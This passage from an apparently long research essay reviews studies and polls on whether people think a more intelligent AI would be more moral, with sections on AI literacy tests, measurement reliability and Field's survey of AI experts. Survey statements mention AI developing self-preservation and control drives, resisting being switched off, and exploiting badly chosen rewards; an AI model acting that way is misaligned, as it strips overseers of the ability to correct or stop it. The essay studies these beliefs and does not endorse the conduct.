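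Participants expected greater intelligence to improve an AI's competence more than its motivation. In Study 2b, for example, the average competence rating rose from 2.22 to 4.73, and the average motivation rating from 2.76 to 4.51. The increase in motivation is still large, and it conflicts with the divergence belief. Participants had read only that the AI had become better at achieving its goals, whatever they were, and they inferred that it would care more about others.

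Myers and Everett measure the size of such effects with d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. When people rate something twice, the divisor is the standard deviation of the changes in their ratings. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The boost in intelligence raised perceived moral motivation by d = 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for Tom.

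This contrast is surprising because the case for linking intelligence to morality is stronger for humans, who depend on cooperation and often suffer when they treat others badly. Myers and Everett suggest that people think human morality comes partly from intuition, which Tom has regardless of his intelligence, while a machine would have to work out right and wrong by reasoning.

The contrast deserves little weight, though. Tom's motivation started at 3.94, so he had less room to improve, and he still finished slightly ahead of the AI at 4.78. In Study 2a, where separate groups rated the intelligent and unintelligent versions, the effects were almost identical (d = 0.89 for the AI and 0.88 for Tom). In Study 3, the expected increase in motivation did not differ reliably between Tom and the AI. The evidence that people infer good motives from intelligence is much firmer than the evidence that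 they do so more readily for machines.

The motivation questions were also imperfect. The fairness question mentioned being unbiased and impartial, which some people may regard as a matter of accurate calculation. The question on helping others may have reminded people that they use AI assistants for help. Someone could give high ratings on both without believing that the machine cares about anyone.

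### Less moral than the average person

Participants did not expect a superintelligent AI to be exceptionally moral. Myers and Everett also had them compare the agent's morality with an average person's, on a scale from -3 (much less) to 3 (much more) (full results are in the supplement). In each of the four pilots and in Studies 1a and 1b, people rated even the highly intelligent AI below the average person. In Study 1b, the rating rose from -1.62 to -0.54 when the AI was superintelligent. For moral motivation, people rated the intelligent AI about equal to the average person in Study 2a (-0.03) and slightly higher in Study 2b (0.35).

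So these participants mostly denied (b), but many of them may have accepted (c), that advanced AI will not share human values without special effort. Someone could hold both views by thinking that intelligence improves an AI's values, but not enough to reach an ordinary human standard. The results therefore don't show that the British public expects alignment by default.

The starting point also matters, because OmegaAI began with very low intelligence in Studies 1b, 2b and 3. A machine that barely understands its surroundings can't care about fairness in any useful sense, so participants may have thought that a machine needs some intelligence to have moral motives at all. A firm believer in the orthogonality thesis could agree with that. The dispute about advanced AI is mainly over what happens when an already capable system becomes far more capable.

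Pilot C is the best guide to that question, because OmegaAI started out comparable to ChatGPT before becoming superintelligent. Its morality rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46 (d = 0.22), and people trusted it slightly less. In Pilot D, where OmegaAI began as a rudimentary autonomous agent, the increase in morality was somewhat larger (d = 0.38). Neither pilot separated competence from motivation, so some of these small increases may reflect a belief that the AI would merely know more about ethics. The public may therefore have a strong tendency to infer good values from intelligence when comparing a stupid machine with a clever one, but only a weak one when a clever machine becomes cleverer.

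### Kinder and more dangerous

People generally don't find a smarter AI safer, even when they think it is more moral. In Study 3, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46).

An AI could have better motives and still be more dangerous. Even with excellent intentions, it could make a mistake or obey someone with worse intentions, and a superintelligent AI's mistakes would presumably be bigger. Participants who expected a larger improvement in the agent's moral motivation tended to expect less danger, but the average participant still expected greater ability to add more danger than better motives removed.

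The averages don't prove that the same people expected both changes, since some participants could have moved only the motivation sliders and others only the danger slider. If the answers were roughly normally distributed, the reported averages and standard deviations imply that about 82% expected more moral motivation and about 68% expected more danger, so at least half expected both. The true overlap could be lower if many people left the danger slider at zero.

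This affects how to interpret almost every poll about AI, because fearing AI doesn't prove that someone holds the divergence belief. Suppose a pollster asks two people whether advanced AI is dangerous. One thinks that intelligence does nothing to improve a machine's goals. The other thinks that a superintelligence would have good goals but that nobody should have so much power. Both answer yes, but the second person rejects the divergence belief and is more like the average participant in Study 3.

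The results for danger were also far less consistent than those for morality. Greater intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in Pilots A, C and D and in Study 3, slightly less dangerous in Pilot B and Study 2b, and neither more nor less dangerous in the other three studies. Participants in Studies 2b and 3 read much the same story but gave opposite answers. The main difference was that participants in one study rated the AI's danger before and after the breakthrough, while those in the other rated the change itself. When such a small difference in method can reverse the result, it is hard to say whether the public thinks more intelligent AI is more dangerous.

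Judging by their trust ratings, participants may have understood the difference between knowing what is right and caring about it. In Myers and Everett's Study 3, among people who expected the same change in moral motivation, those who expected a larger increase in moral competence trusted the agent slightly less. Perhaps they were imagining an agent that understood right and wrong better without caring more about them, which is close to the possibility that worries Dung.

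### Why people might make the inference

One possible explanation is the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality improve our opinion of a person's other qualities. Myers and Everett doubt that it fully explains the results. In Study 1b, a boost in morality raised perceived intelligence more than a boost in intelligence raised perceived morality, whereas a simple halo should work equally in both directions. Participants also distinguished between competence and motivation, and often thought that the more intelligent AI was more dangerous. These patterns count against a halo that affects every trait to the same degree. A partial halo is still possible, and the increase in perceived trustworthiness in most of the studies looks quite like one.

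Another possibility is that people trust AI developers and assume that any company clever enough to build a superintelligence would also have taken care to make it behave well. They would then be attributing the AI's good values to its developers, and could accept (b) without contradiction. Myers and Everett reply that the breakthrough in their stories improved only the AI's intelligence, and that people drew the same inference about Tom, who had no developer.

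Americans, at least, don't seem to trust AI developers much. According to the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, only 23% of US adults trusted AI companies in 2023. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 29% agreed that developers design generative AI to serve the public's best interest, and 42% disagreed. These figures weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because Myers and Everett's participants were British, and a person may think that a company puts profit first and still expect it to avoid selling a product that would kill people.

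Participants may also have been making a reasonable inference from real systems. Takemoto found that larger language models tend to make moral judgments closer to those of humans, and by 2023 ChatGPT was visibly cleverer and more polite than older chatbots. Myers and Everett accept that this could justify expecting more moral competence. They think it is a much weaker reason to expect more moral motivation, because alignment training makes a system behave as if it cares, and the system might not actually care.

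This reply is less decisive than it looks. It is an open question whether language models have motives, and whether training could give them good ones. Participants may also have meant only that a smarter AI would act as if it cared, a view that today's systems would give some support. The more serious problem is that the stories never mentioned alignment training. Participants could have imagined that the company behind the breakthrough kept training its AI to behave well, in which case their answers would be about AI development as a whole, not intelligence alone.

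Myers and Everett's main worry still applies despite this objection. If today's more capable models behave better because companies work on their behaviour, someone who credits the models' intelligence is wrong about the cause. That person would have no reason to worry when a company released a very capable model without that work, and might see little point in paying for it.

Finally, people may apply their beliefs about clever humans to AI. The similar results for Tom and OmegaAI in Studies 2a and 3 fit this explanation. But Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Koverola and others in which people associated superhuman cognitive ability from brain technology with immorality. If people do judge AI by their beliefs about humans, those beliefs must depend a good deal on how the human became so clever.

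### Did familiarity with AI make a difference?

Myers and Everett's participants also rated how much they knew about AI, how it works and how it is used. If familiarity led people to the divergence belief, those who rated themselves highly should have been less inclined to infer morality from intelligence.

The supplement gives almost no evidence that people more familiar with AI are more likely to separate its capability from its goals. In Pilots A and B, greater intelligence raised the AI's perceived morality by about the same amount whether or not people considered themselves familiar with AI. Familiarity made no detectable difference in Pilot D or in any of the five main studies. Pilot C is a partial exception. People who felt more familiar with AI gave lower morality ratings than others did after a breakthrough in the AI's intelligence, but they also did so after a breakthrough in its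 morality, so they may have been sceptical of breakthroughs in general.

Self-reported familiarity is a weak measure of technical knowledge, because people who use ChatGPT every day may feel they know a lot about AI without knowing how it is trained. In Studies 1b, 2a, 2b and 3, Myers and Everett added a short quiz from the Pew Research Center. In one question, participants chose which of several forms of customer service used AI (the answer was a chatbot). Study 3 is the clearest test because its participants directly rated the effect of greater intelligence. Those with higher quiz scores expected it to improve moral motivation about as much as everyone else did.

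But the quiz tested whether people could recognise AI in everyday products, not whether they knew how AI systems work. It was also so easy that it did not separate people well, and most participants in Study 2b answered every question correctly. The analyses of familiarity and quiz scores were exploratory, and Myers and Everett did not choose the sample sizes with them in mind. The results make a large effect of self-reported familiarity unlikely, but they provide little evidence about technical knowledge.

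A comparison with machine-learning researchers would be more informative. In the last section, we roughly estimated that a large majority of researchers may hold the divergence belief. Myers and Everett's average participant does not. We would expect this gap if technical knowledge made a difference, but the different questions could also explain it, since the researchers judged arguments about badly specified objectives and the public rated a fictional AI. The grant application for Everett's project included plans to recruit trained philosophers and AI industry experts for some experiments, but Everett lists only UK residents from Prolific as participants in these nine experiments.

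Prolific users aren't typical of the public either. When the Sentience Institute compared a US sample from Prolific with a nationally representative one, the Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. They also saw less risk in AI, even after the institute adjusted for demographic differences. If British users are similar, Myers and Everett's danger ratings are probably lower than the general public's would be. The public might also infer kindness from intelligence more or less often than these participants did, but it is harder to guess which.

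### Polls about AI's values

A few national polls have asked about AI's values, though they concern existing systems and don't vary how intelligent the AI is.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) reports results from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which tracks Americans' attitudes to AI. In 2023, US adults rated large language models on scales from 0 to 100. The average was 42.2 for upholding human values, 41.7 for understanding them and 45.7 for keeping goals that are safe for humans. All three are a little below the midpoint, which may mean mild scepticism or just that many people didn't know and chose a number near the middle. The first two averages are oddly close, since a language model trained on thousands of books on ethics should be better at understanding human values than at upholding them. Many respondents may not have separated the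 two.

Eom and colleagues asked more recently about moral competence. Of their respondents, 20% agreed that generative AI can distinguish right from wrong, and 56% disagreed. 22% agreed that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in March and April how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. 23% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and 64% "not much" or "not at all". Slightly more, 32%, trusted it to make unbiased decisions.

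The polls don't show whether this distrust comes from the divergence belief, because respondents could give the same answers for different reasons. A person who thinks that AI can't tell right from wrong may believe that it isn't intelligent enough yet. That person would expect a future system to do better, as Myers and Everett's participants did, and would reject (b). Another person may think that current chatbots are already clever and that their cleverness hasn't made them more moral. A third may trust the AI's judgment entirely but object on principle to machines making ethical decisions.

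Eom and colleagues also found that 42% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Someone who believes this has little reason to wonder what goals a superintelligence would have, because they would expect it to have the goals of whoever gave the orders. They might be very afraid of AI but have considered only claim (d).

Many other recent polls measure only worry, general trust or support for regulation:

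- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March. It found that 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one.
- Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that 64% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. On health care they were almost evenly divided.
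- An Economist/YouGov poll in February 2026 found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, without specifying what they would be trusting it to do.

A survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 came slightly closer to (c). Half of the respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards, according to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. The condition "without proper safeguards" resembles "without special effort" in (c). But safeguards could include locks against hackers and terrorists as well as work on the AI's values, and the question was about harm. It is also hard to disagree that something powerful would be harmful without *proper* safeguards, since many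 people would take "proper" to mean whatever prevents the harm.

### Policymakers

Myers and Everett warn that policymakers who expect smarter AI to be safer may see less need to require safety work. But their participants were members of the public, and surveys of officials have focused on more practical matters.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 504 in 2023 to see how opinions changed in the six months after ChatGPT's release (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). They asked what effects AI would have on local communities and the nation, which regulations officials supported, and how prepared officials felt. The officials expressed both concern and optimism. Hatz and colleagues did not ask whether AI would share human values, or whether greater intelligence would improve its goals.

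In April and May 2024, ICMA, an association of city and county managers, ran a survey on the use of AI in local services. Most of the 635 responses came from the chief administrators of local governments. The most common concern, mentioned by 70% of respondents, was that people would use AI to produce disinformation. This is a fear of misuse, so it doesn't show whether officials expect an AI to develop bad goals of its own.

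In *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki report on a smaller survey of 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages. The survey was about how open the leaders were to consumer AI tools, which many of their governments were already using.

All three surveys cover local government, and none measures whether policymakers believe that an AI's capability and its goals can vary independently. A town manager choosing software to answer residents' questions has little practical need for an opinion on a superintelligence's goals. National legislators and their specialist advisers have more reason to form one, because they may have to decide whether developers must prove that a highly capable system is safe, and their views could be quite different.

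If officials have no special knowledge of AI, the best available guess is that they think much as Myers and Everett's participants did, and expect a more intelligent AI to be somewhat more moral and possibly more dangerous. This guess could be wrong because officials spend more time than most people listening to companies, campaigners and researchers who disagree about AI, and may have picked up arguments that the average Prolific participant had never heard.

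## How can knowledge of AI be measured?

To test whether knowledge predicts the divergence belief, researchers need to measure how much each person knows. They can ask people to rate their own knowledge, look at their credentials (degrees, jobs and publications), or give them a test. The choice matters because these methods often rank the same people quite differently.

### Asking people how much they know

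Self-rating is the easiest and most common method. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) identified 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and judge AI systems. In 13 of them, people rated themselves. The question can be short. For example, *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* asked people how far they agreed that they had "a solid understanding of artificial intelligence".

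People's ratings of their own AI knowledge show how confident they are, but are a poor guide to what they know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which the same people rated their AI literacy and took a test. The average correlation was 0.055, so the two measures shared about 0.3% of their variance. The 95% confidence interval ran from -0.047 to 0.156, so there may be no relationship. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of one questionnaire, so the result might not apply to other scales.

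That questionnaire also covers skills such as using and recognising AI, which may explain some of the mismatch. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta AI literacy scale* that the highest of the three correlations, 0.21 in a sample of 120 adults, was for the part of the questionnaire about knowing and understanding AI.

But even closely matched questionnaires and tests can correlate only weakly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, designed one of each around the same framework and gave them to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The twelve correlations between four kinds of self-rating and three kinds of test score ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The highest was between teachers' ratings of their own understanding of AI concepts and their scores on questions about concepts.

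Self-ratings are also poor predictors of what people can do. In *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024), 83 students interpreted charts with help from a chatbot. Students with higher scores on a test of AI knowledge did better, but those who rated themselves as better at using ChatGPT did not. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-ratings didn't predict how well they managed their use of a language model in a science task, or how well they did on the task.

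### Claiming to know things that don't exist

People sometimes claim to know about things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people about financial concepts, some of them invented. Those who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented concepts, regardless of how much they really knew. Similarly, people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology in particular.

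The link remained when the researchers warned participants that some of the concepts were fictitious, which suggests that people weren't just trying to impress the researchers. In another experiment, Atir and colleagues gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. The easy quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist.

Using a chatbot every day or taking a short course on AI might have the same effect as the easy quiz. The Taiwanese data weakly support this. When Zhang and colleagues analysed teachers with and without previous AI training separately, they found a group that mildly overrated itself only among those with training, where it made up 75 of the 186 teachers.

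A follow-up, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), found that true experts were less likely to overclaim, while people who merely saw themselves as experts were more likely to. So self-ratings may be more trustworthy among machine-learning researchers than among the public. This also makes it risky to compare the two groups' self-ratings, because "very familiar" could mean different things in each.

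A survey can check for overclaiming by mixing invented terms with real ones. For example, it could list "reward hacking", which is real, next to "inverse token damping", which is not, and give less weight to the ratings of people who say they know both. This would be especially useful in a study of beliefs about AI because, if people who overclaim also tend to give strong opinions, self-rated knowledge could correlate with a belief even if actual knowledge was unrelated to it.

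### Credentials

Degrees, jobs and publications are harder to exaggerate. They show that an examiner, employer or reviewer once judged someone's work good enough. They are also easy to collect, which is why surveys of AI researchers usually recruit people who have published at leading conferences.

A background in computing is a coarse measure of AI knowledge. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, gave a 51-question test called AICOS to 514 adults in Germany, 105 of whom had a background in computing. The computing group scored higher on average, but the overlap was large. If scores were roughly normally distributed, a random person from the computing group would outscore a random person from outside it only about 63% of the time. The paper reports that computing background explained 5% of the variance in scores, but its group averages imply closer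 to 3%. People who worked in science and research did slightly better than the computing group, averaging 32.4 correct answers against 31.7.

A background in computing doesn't necessarily include knowledge of AI, since it could mean maintaining a company's website. Publications are more specific, but an expert on computer vision may know little about how companies train chatbots. Credentials also come with an employer, a salary and colleagues, all of which could affect a person's beliefs. If people at AI companies had unusual views about AI's goals, their job titles alone wouldn't show whether knowledge was the reason.

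### What the tests ask

A test is the most direct measure of knowledge, provided that its questions are good. These examples come from AICOS, whose questions and answers are in *Items in the AICOS Long Version*, and from GLAT, the test that Jin and colleagues developed for students:

- What is "inference" in an AI system? (Applying a trained model to new data.)
- What is a central sign that a machine-learning model is good? (It predicts the test data well. These are examples that developers keep out of training.)
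- What can go wrong if the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training, is too large? (The resulting model is less than optimal.)
- What is a "token" in a large language model? (A unit of text, such as a word or part of a word.)

These are much closer to technical knowledge than the Pew quiz that Myers and Everett used.

A good test also needs to be reliable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. Test developers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who get one question right also tend to get the others right. They commonly want an alpha of at least 0.7.

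The table gives alpha for six tests. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) describe AILIT and its short version, both tests for university students, in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*.

| Test | Questions | People tested | Reliability (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICOS | 51 | 514 adults in Germany | 0.83 |
| AICOS, short version | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.71 |
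| GLAT | 20 | 355 students | 0.80 |
| AILIT | 28 | About 730 students in Germany, the UK and the US | 0.74 |
| AILIT, short version | 10 | The same students | 0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues' test for teachers | 18 | 288 teachers and trainees in Taiwan | 0.85 |

A reliable test can still contain bad questions. In one AICOS question, people must identify the application that doesn't use AI, and the correct choice is a chatbot that answers predefined questions. In the Pew quiz, a chatbot was the correct example of customer service that uses AI. Someone who has only learned that chatbots use AI would get the Pew question right and the AICOS question wrong.

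Questions also go out of date, as Lintner warns. One GLAT question is whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately. The expected answer is presumably yes, because a model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, but many chatbots can now search the web, so a well-informed person might answer no.

Another problem is that anyone taking a test at home can ask a chatbot for the answers. Markus and colleagues had participants promise not to use any aids and tracked whether they switched browser tabs, but the tracking wouldn't catch someone using a chatbot on a phone.

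### Too easy for researchers

None of these tests is hard enough to measure differences in knowledge among machine-learning researchers. GLAT is most precise for students of below-average ability and gets less precise as ability rises. AICOS is most precise for people slightly above its sample's average and has few questions hard enough for those at the very top. Even on the teachers' test, 19 people scored so high that Zhang and colleagues suggest adding harder questions. Lintner describes telling supervised from unsupervised learning (training with and without labelled examples) as specialised, advanced knowledge, but introductory machine-learning courses cover it in the first weeks.

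A researcher who took AICOS would probably get nearly everything right, but lose an occasional mark because some answers marked wrong can be true. For example, one of the wrong answers to the learning-rate question is that training produces a totally ineffective model, but a learning rate that is far too large can stop a model from learning anything.

The reliabilities in the table wouldn't hold for researchers either. Suppose that in a public sample, real differences account for 80 units of variance and chance accounts for 20, so the reliability is 0.8. If real differences among researchers account for only 20 units and chance still accounts for 20, the reliability of the same test drops to 0.5.

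A test for researchers would need harder questions. One question could be why developers who train a model on human feedback often penalise it for moving too far from the original model. A good answer is that the system scoring the model's replies only roughly approximates human judgment, so without the penalty, training may produce bad replies that score well.

### Knowing the technology and knowing the arguments

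That last question shows that technical knowledge and knowledge of the safety literature overlap. But an engineer may have watched many systems exploit badly chosen rewards without having read any Bostrom, and a philosopher may be able to explain instrumental convergence without knowing what a learning rate is. Most of the machine-learning researchers whom Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment, so technical credentials don't guarantee familiarity with the safety literature.

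AI literacy tests barely cover that literature. GLAT's developers wrote a question about why model alignment is important, but dropped it and four others for failing to separate strong students from weak ones. This could mean that knowing about alignment has little to do with knowing about AI in general, but the question itself may have been flawed. Two of its options were reasonable answers: that alignment makes AI systems safer and better at reflecting human values, and that it brings a model's responses closer to users' requests.

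Researchers have therefore tended to rely on self-ratings here too. Severin Field, for example, asked AI experts to rate how familiar they were with safety concepts. The two informal polls about the orthogonality thesis show why this is a problem, because on a familiarity scale, everyone who recognised the term would have counted as knowing it, whatever they thought it meant.

To find out whether technical knowledge or knowledge of the safety arguments matters, a study would have to test both in the same people. If it tested only technical knowledge and found a link with the divergence belief, that might be because people who know more about the technology are also more likely to have come across the safety arguments.

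### Tests that assume the answer

A test of safety-literature knowledge could easily become circular. Suppose it includes the question "True or false: a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal." If "true" earns a mark, people who accept the orthogonality thesis get a higher score for accepting it. The scoring would then create a correlation between measured knowledge and acceptance of the thesis, even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

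One circular question in ten is enough to create a misleading correlation between knowledge and belief. Suppose the other nine are unrelated to the belief and about as consistent with each other as those in the short version of AILIT. If people answer the circular question the same way when it appears again as the measure of their belief, their total score will correlate with the belief at about 0.2, which would look like a respectable finding in this field.

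A fair question is about what the thesis says, and leaves open whether it is true. For example, it could ask which of these is the orthogonality thesis:

- Highly intelligent agents usually have harmful goals.
- An agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
- Agents with very different final goals would seek similar means.
- Intelligent agents can't understand morality.

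The second answer is correct, and the third describes instrumental convergence. Müller and Cannon argue against the thesis, but they would answer this question correctly. Researchers could check the whole test by giving it to well-informed people on both sides of the debate and removing any question on which the two sides differ. The test should also cover the critics' arguments, such as the one from moral realism and internalism. Otherwise it would partly measure which side's work someone has read.

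Existing AI literacy tests score some opinions as knowledge. One GLAT question is whether we should restrict what generative AI produces, with two reasons for yes and two for no as the options. This is a question about policy, whichever answer is marked correct. In AICOS, the correct answer to who is responsible when generative AI spreads false information is that it's unclear, so a lawyer with a firm view on liability would lose a mark. Studies that use these tests to measure attitudes to AI regulation should leave such questions out.

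The test that Hornberger and colleagues shortened has included the question "What makes AI intelligent?", which is closer to the subject of orthogonality. The only sensible option is that AI acts rationally to achieve a particular goal as well as possible. This is nearly Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which Müller and Cannon dispute. The similarity probably does little harm, because the other options are that AI can walk and talk, has an artificial brain, or is at least as intelligent as humans. But an assumption from one side of a debate can get into a test this way without anyone intending it.

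### How poor measures hide a real link

Even a fair test can miss a real relationship if it's unreliable. Random errors in a person's test score have nothing to do with random errors in how they answer a question about their beliefs. The errors therefore add noise to both measures without making them move together, and the correlation shrinks. The attenuation formula gives the expected size of the effect:

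observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose the true correlation between knowledge and the divergence belief is 0.30. Researchers measure knowledge with a short test that has a reliability of 0.6, about the same as the short version of AILIT, and measure the belief with a single question that has a reliability of 0.5. They should expect to observe a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.16. Knowledge would then appear to account for less than 3% of the variance in the belief, when the true figure is 9%.

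The formula can also be rearranged to estimate a true correlation from an observed one. For Zhang and colleagues' highest correlation between self-rated and tested knowledge, 0.24, the estimate is roughly a third. So unreliability explains only a little of the disagreement between those teachers' self-ratings and their test scores. The formula corrects only for random error, though, not for overclaiming or circular questions, which may push a correlation up.

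A smaller correlation takes more people to detect. Statisticians often plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a relationship that exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed is then approximately:

n ≈ 7.85 / (atanh r)² + 3

Here r is the correlation the researchers expect, and atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function on most scientific calculators. It converts r to a scale on which the standard error is about 1/√(n - 3), whatever the size of the correlation. For 80% power at the 5% level, the converted correlation must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the power). The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded sum.

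With perfect measures, detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power would take about 85 people. Detecting the example's observed correlation (0.164 before rounding) takes about 290, and detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780. Gates's 97 interviews would have had 80% power only for an observed correlation of about 0.28 or more. If the measures were as unreliable as those in the example, an observed correlation of 0.28 would require a true correlation above 0.5.

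Improving a study's measures can take less effort than recruiting more people. If the researchers in the example asked four equally good questions about the belief instead of one, the measure's reliability would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and they would need about 180 people instead of 290. Using the full AILIT instead of the short version would reduce the number needed by only about 50 and take each person about seven more minutes.

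## Do researchers who know the safety arguments hold different views?

Few surveys measure people's knowledge of both the technical field and the safety literature. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Those who said they knew the safety terms were somewhat less likely to dismiss the dangers. The evidence that they think differently about AI's goals is weaker, and a handful of people may account for much of the pattern.

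### Who answered, and what they rated

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, about 100 were PhD students in machine learning, and about 20 were Field's contacts on LinkedIn. Most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

Respondents rated their familiarity with each term from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The machine-learning terms were:

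- machine learning algorithms
- logistic regression, a basic method for estimating how likely something is to belong to a category
- empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data
- Markov random fields, a way of drawing the dependencies between many variables as a network

The safety terms were:

- the AI alignment problem
- scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors
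- instrumental convergence
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

The nine statements came from Gates's interviews with machine-learning researchers. Field had Claude pick out the main objections and counterarguments in 42 transcripts, then rewrote the top nine as statements. The table gives a paraphrase of each statement, the share of respondents who agreed, and the average rating in three groups, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

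| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
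| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

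The statements about tools and self-preservation are the closest to the divergence belief, but neither is very close. Someone who rejects the tools statement expects AI to have goals of its own, and might expect those goals to be good. Someone who accepts it can also accept claim (b), that raising an AI's intelligence does not by itself improve its goals, because a brilliant machine that does whatever its owner orders is capable without being good. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that today's language models have no motivations of their own. The respondent used Bostrom's word "orthogonal" to make a different claim, about whether intelligent systems have goals at all.

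The self-preservation statement is a little closer to (c), that advanced AI will not share human values without special effort. In Field's full wording, the drives emerge "spontaneously", so a person who agrees expects AI to acquire at least some aims that nobody gave it. But the statement is mostly about instrumental convergence. Even an AI with excellent values would have some reason to stay switched on, because it could do more good if it kept running.

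### Familiarity and belief

Of the respondents familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Those familiar with the term were also less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (r = -0.23) and slightly more likely to agree that self-preservation drives will emerge (r = 0.17).

The largest gap was over whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But this belief is about human control, and a person may expect an AI to have terrible goals and still expect the off switch to work.

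Familiarity with the alignment problem, by far the best known of the four safety terms, was barely related to any of these beliefs. Its correlation was -0.11 with the tools statement, -0.10 with the statement that people overstate the risks, and 0.04 with the one about self-preservation. Perhaps researchers can pick up the word "alignment" from headlines but need to do some reading to know "instrumental convergence". Or the people who know the rarer terms may mainly be members of the AI safety community, whose views may have other causes.

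The safety researchers rated their own technical knowledge slightly lower than the others rated theirs, especially on harder concepts such as Markov random fields. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms. Neither finding suggests that technical knowledge makes researchers more concerned.

But the four terms are a poor measure of technical knowledge relevant to AI's goals. Almost everyone knew the first two, so those ratings can't distinguish between experts. None of the four is about how developers train a chatbot or reward it for good answers. Markov random fields were also more popular before the current wave of AI, so knowing them may partly reflect when someone studied.

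Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. The abstract supports this with an incorrect figure, that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% must have known it a little, so together with the 21%, at least 37% had heard of it.

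The abstract therefore makes the experts look less informed than they were. Although 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least 14% of respondents accepted the idea despite having, at most, heard of the term. They may have reached the conclusion themselves or come across the argument in a film or newspaper.

Researchers can know the argument well and still reject it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and argues that they fail to establish the version needed to show that AI is an existential risk. Its author would presumably choose "know it well" on Field's scale. If more critics wrote papers like this, the link between familiarity and concern could weaken even as researchers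 learned more about the argument.

### How many people are behind the percentages?

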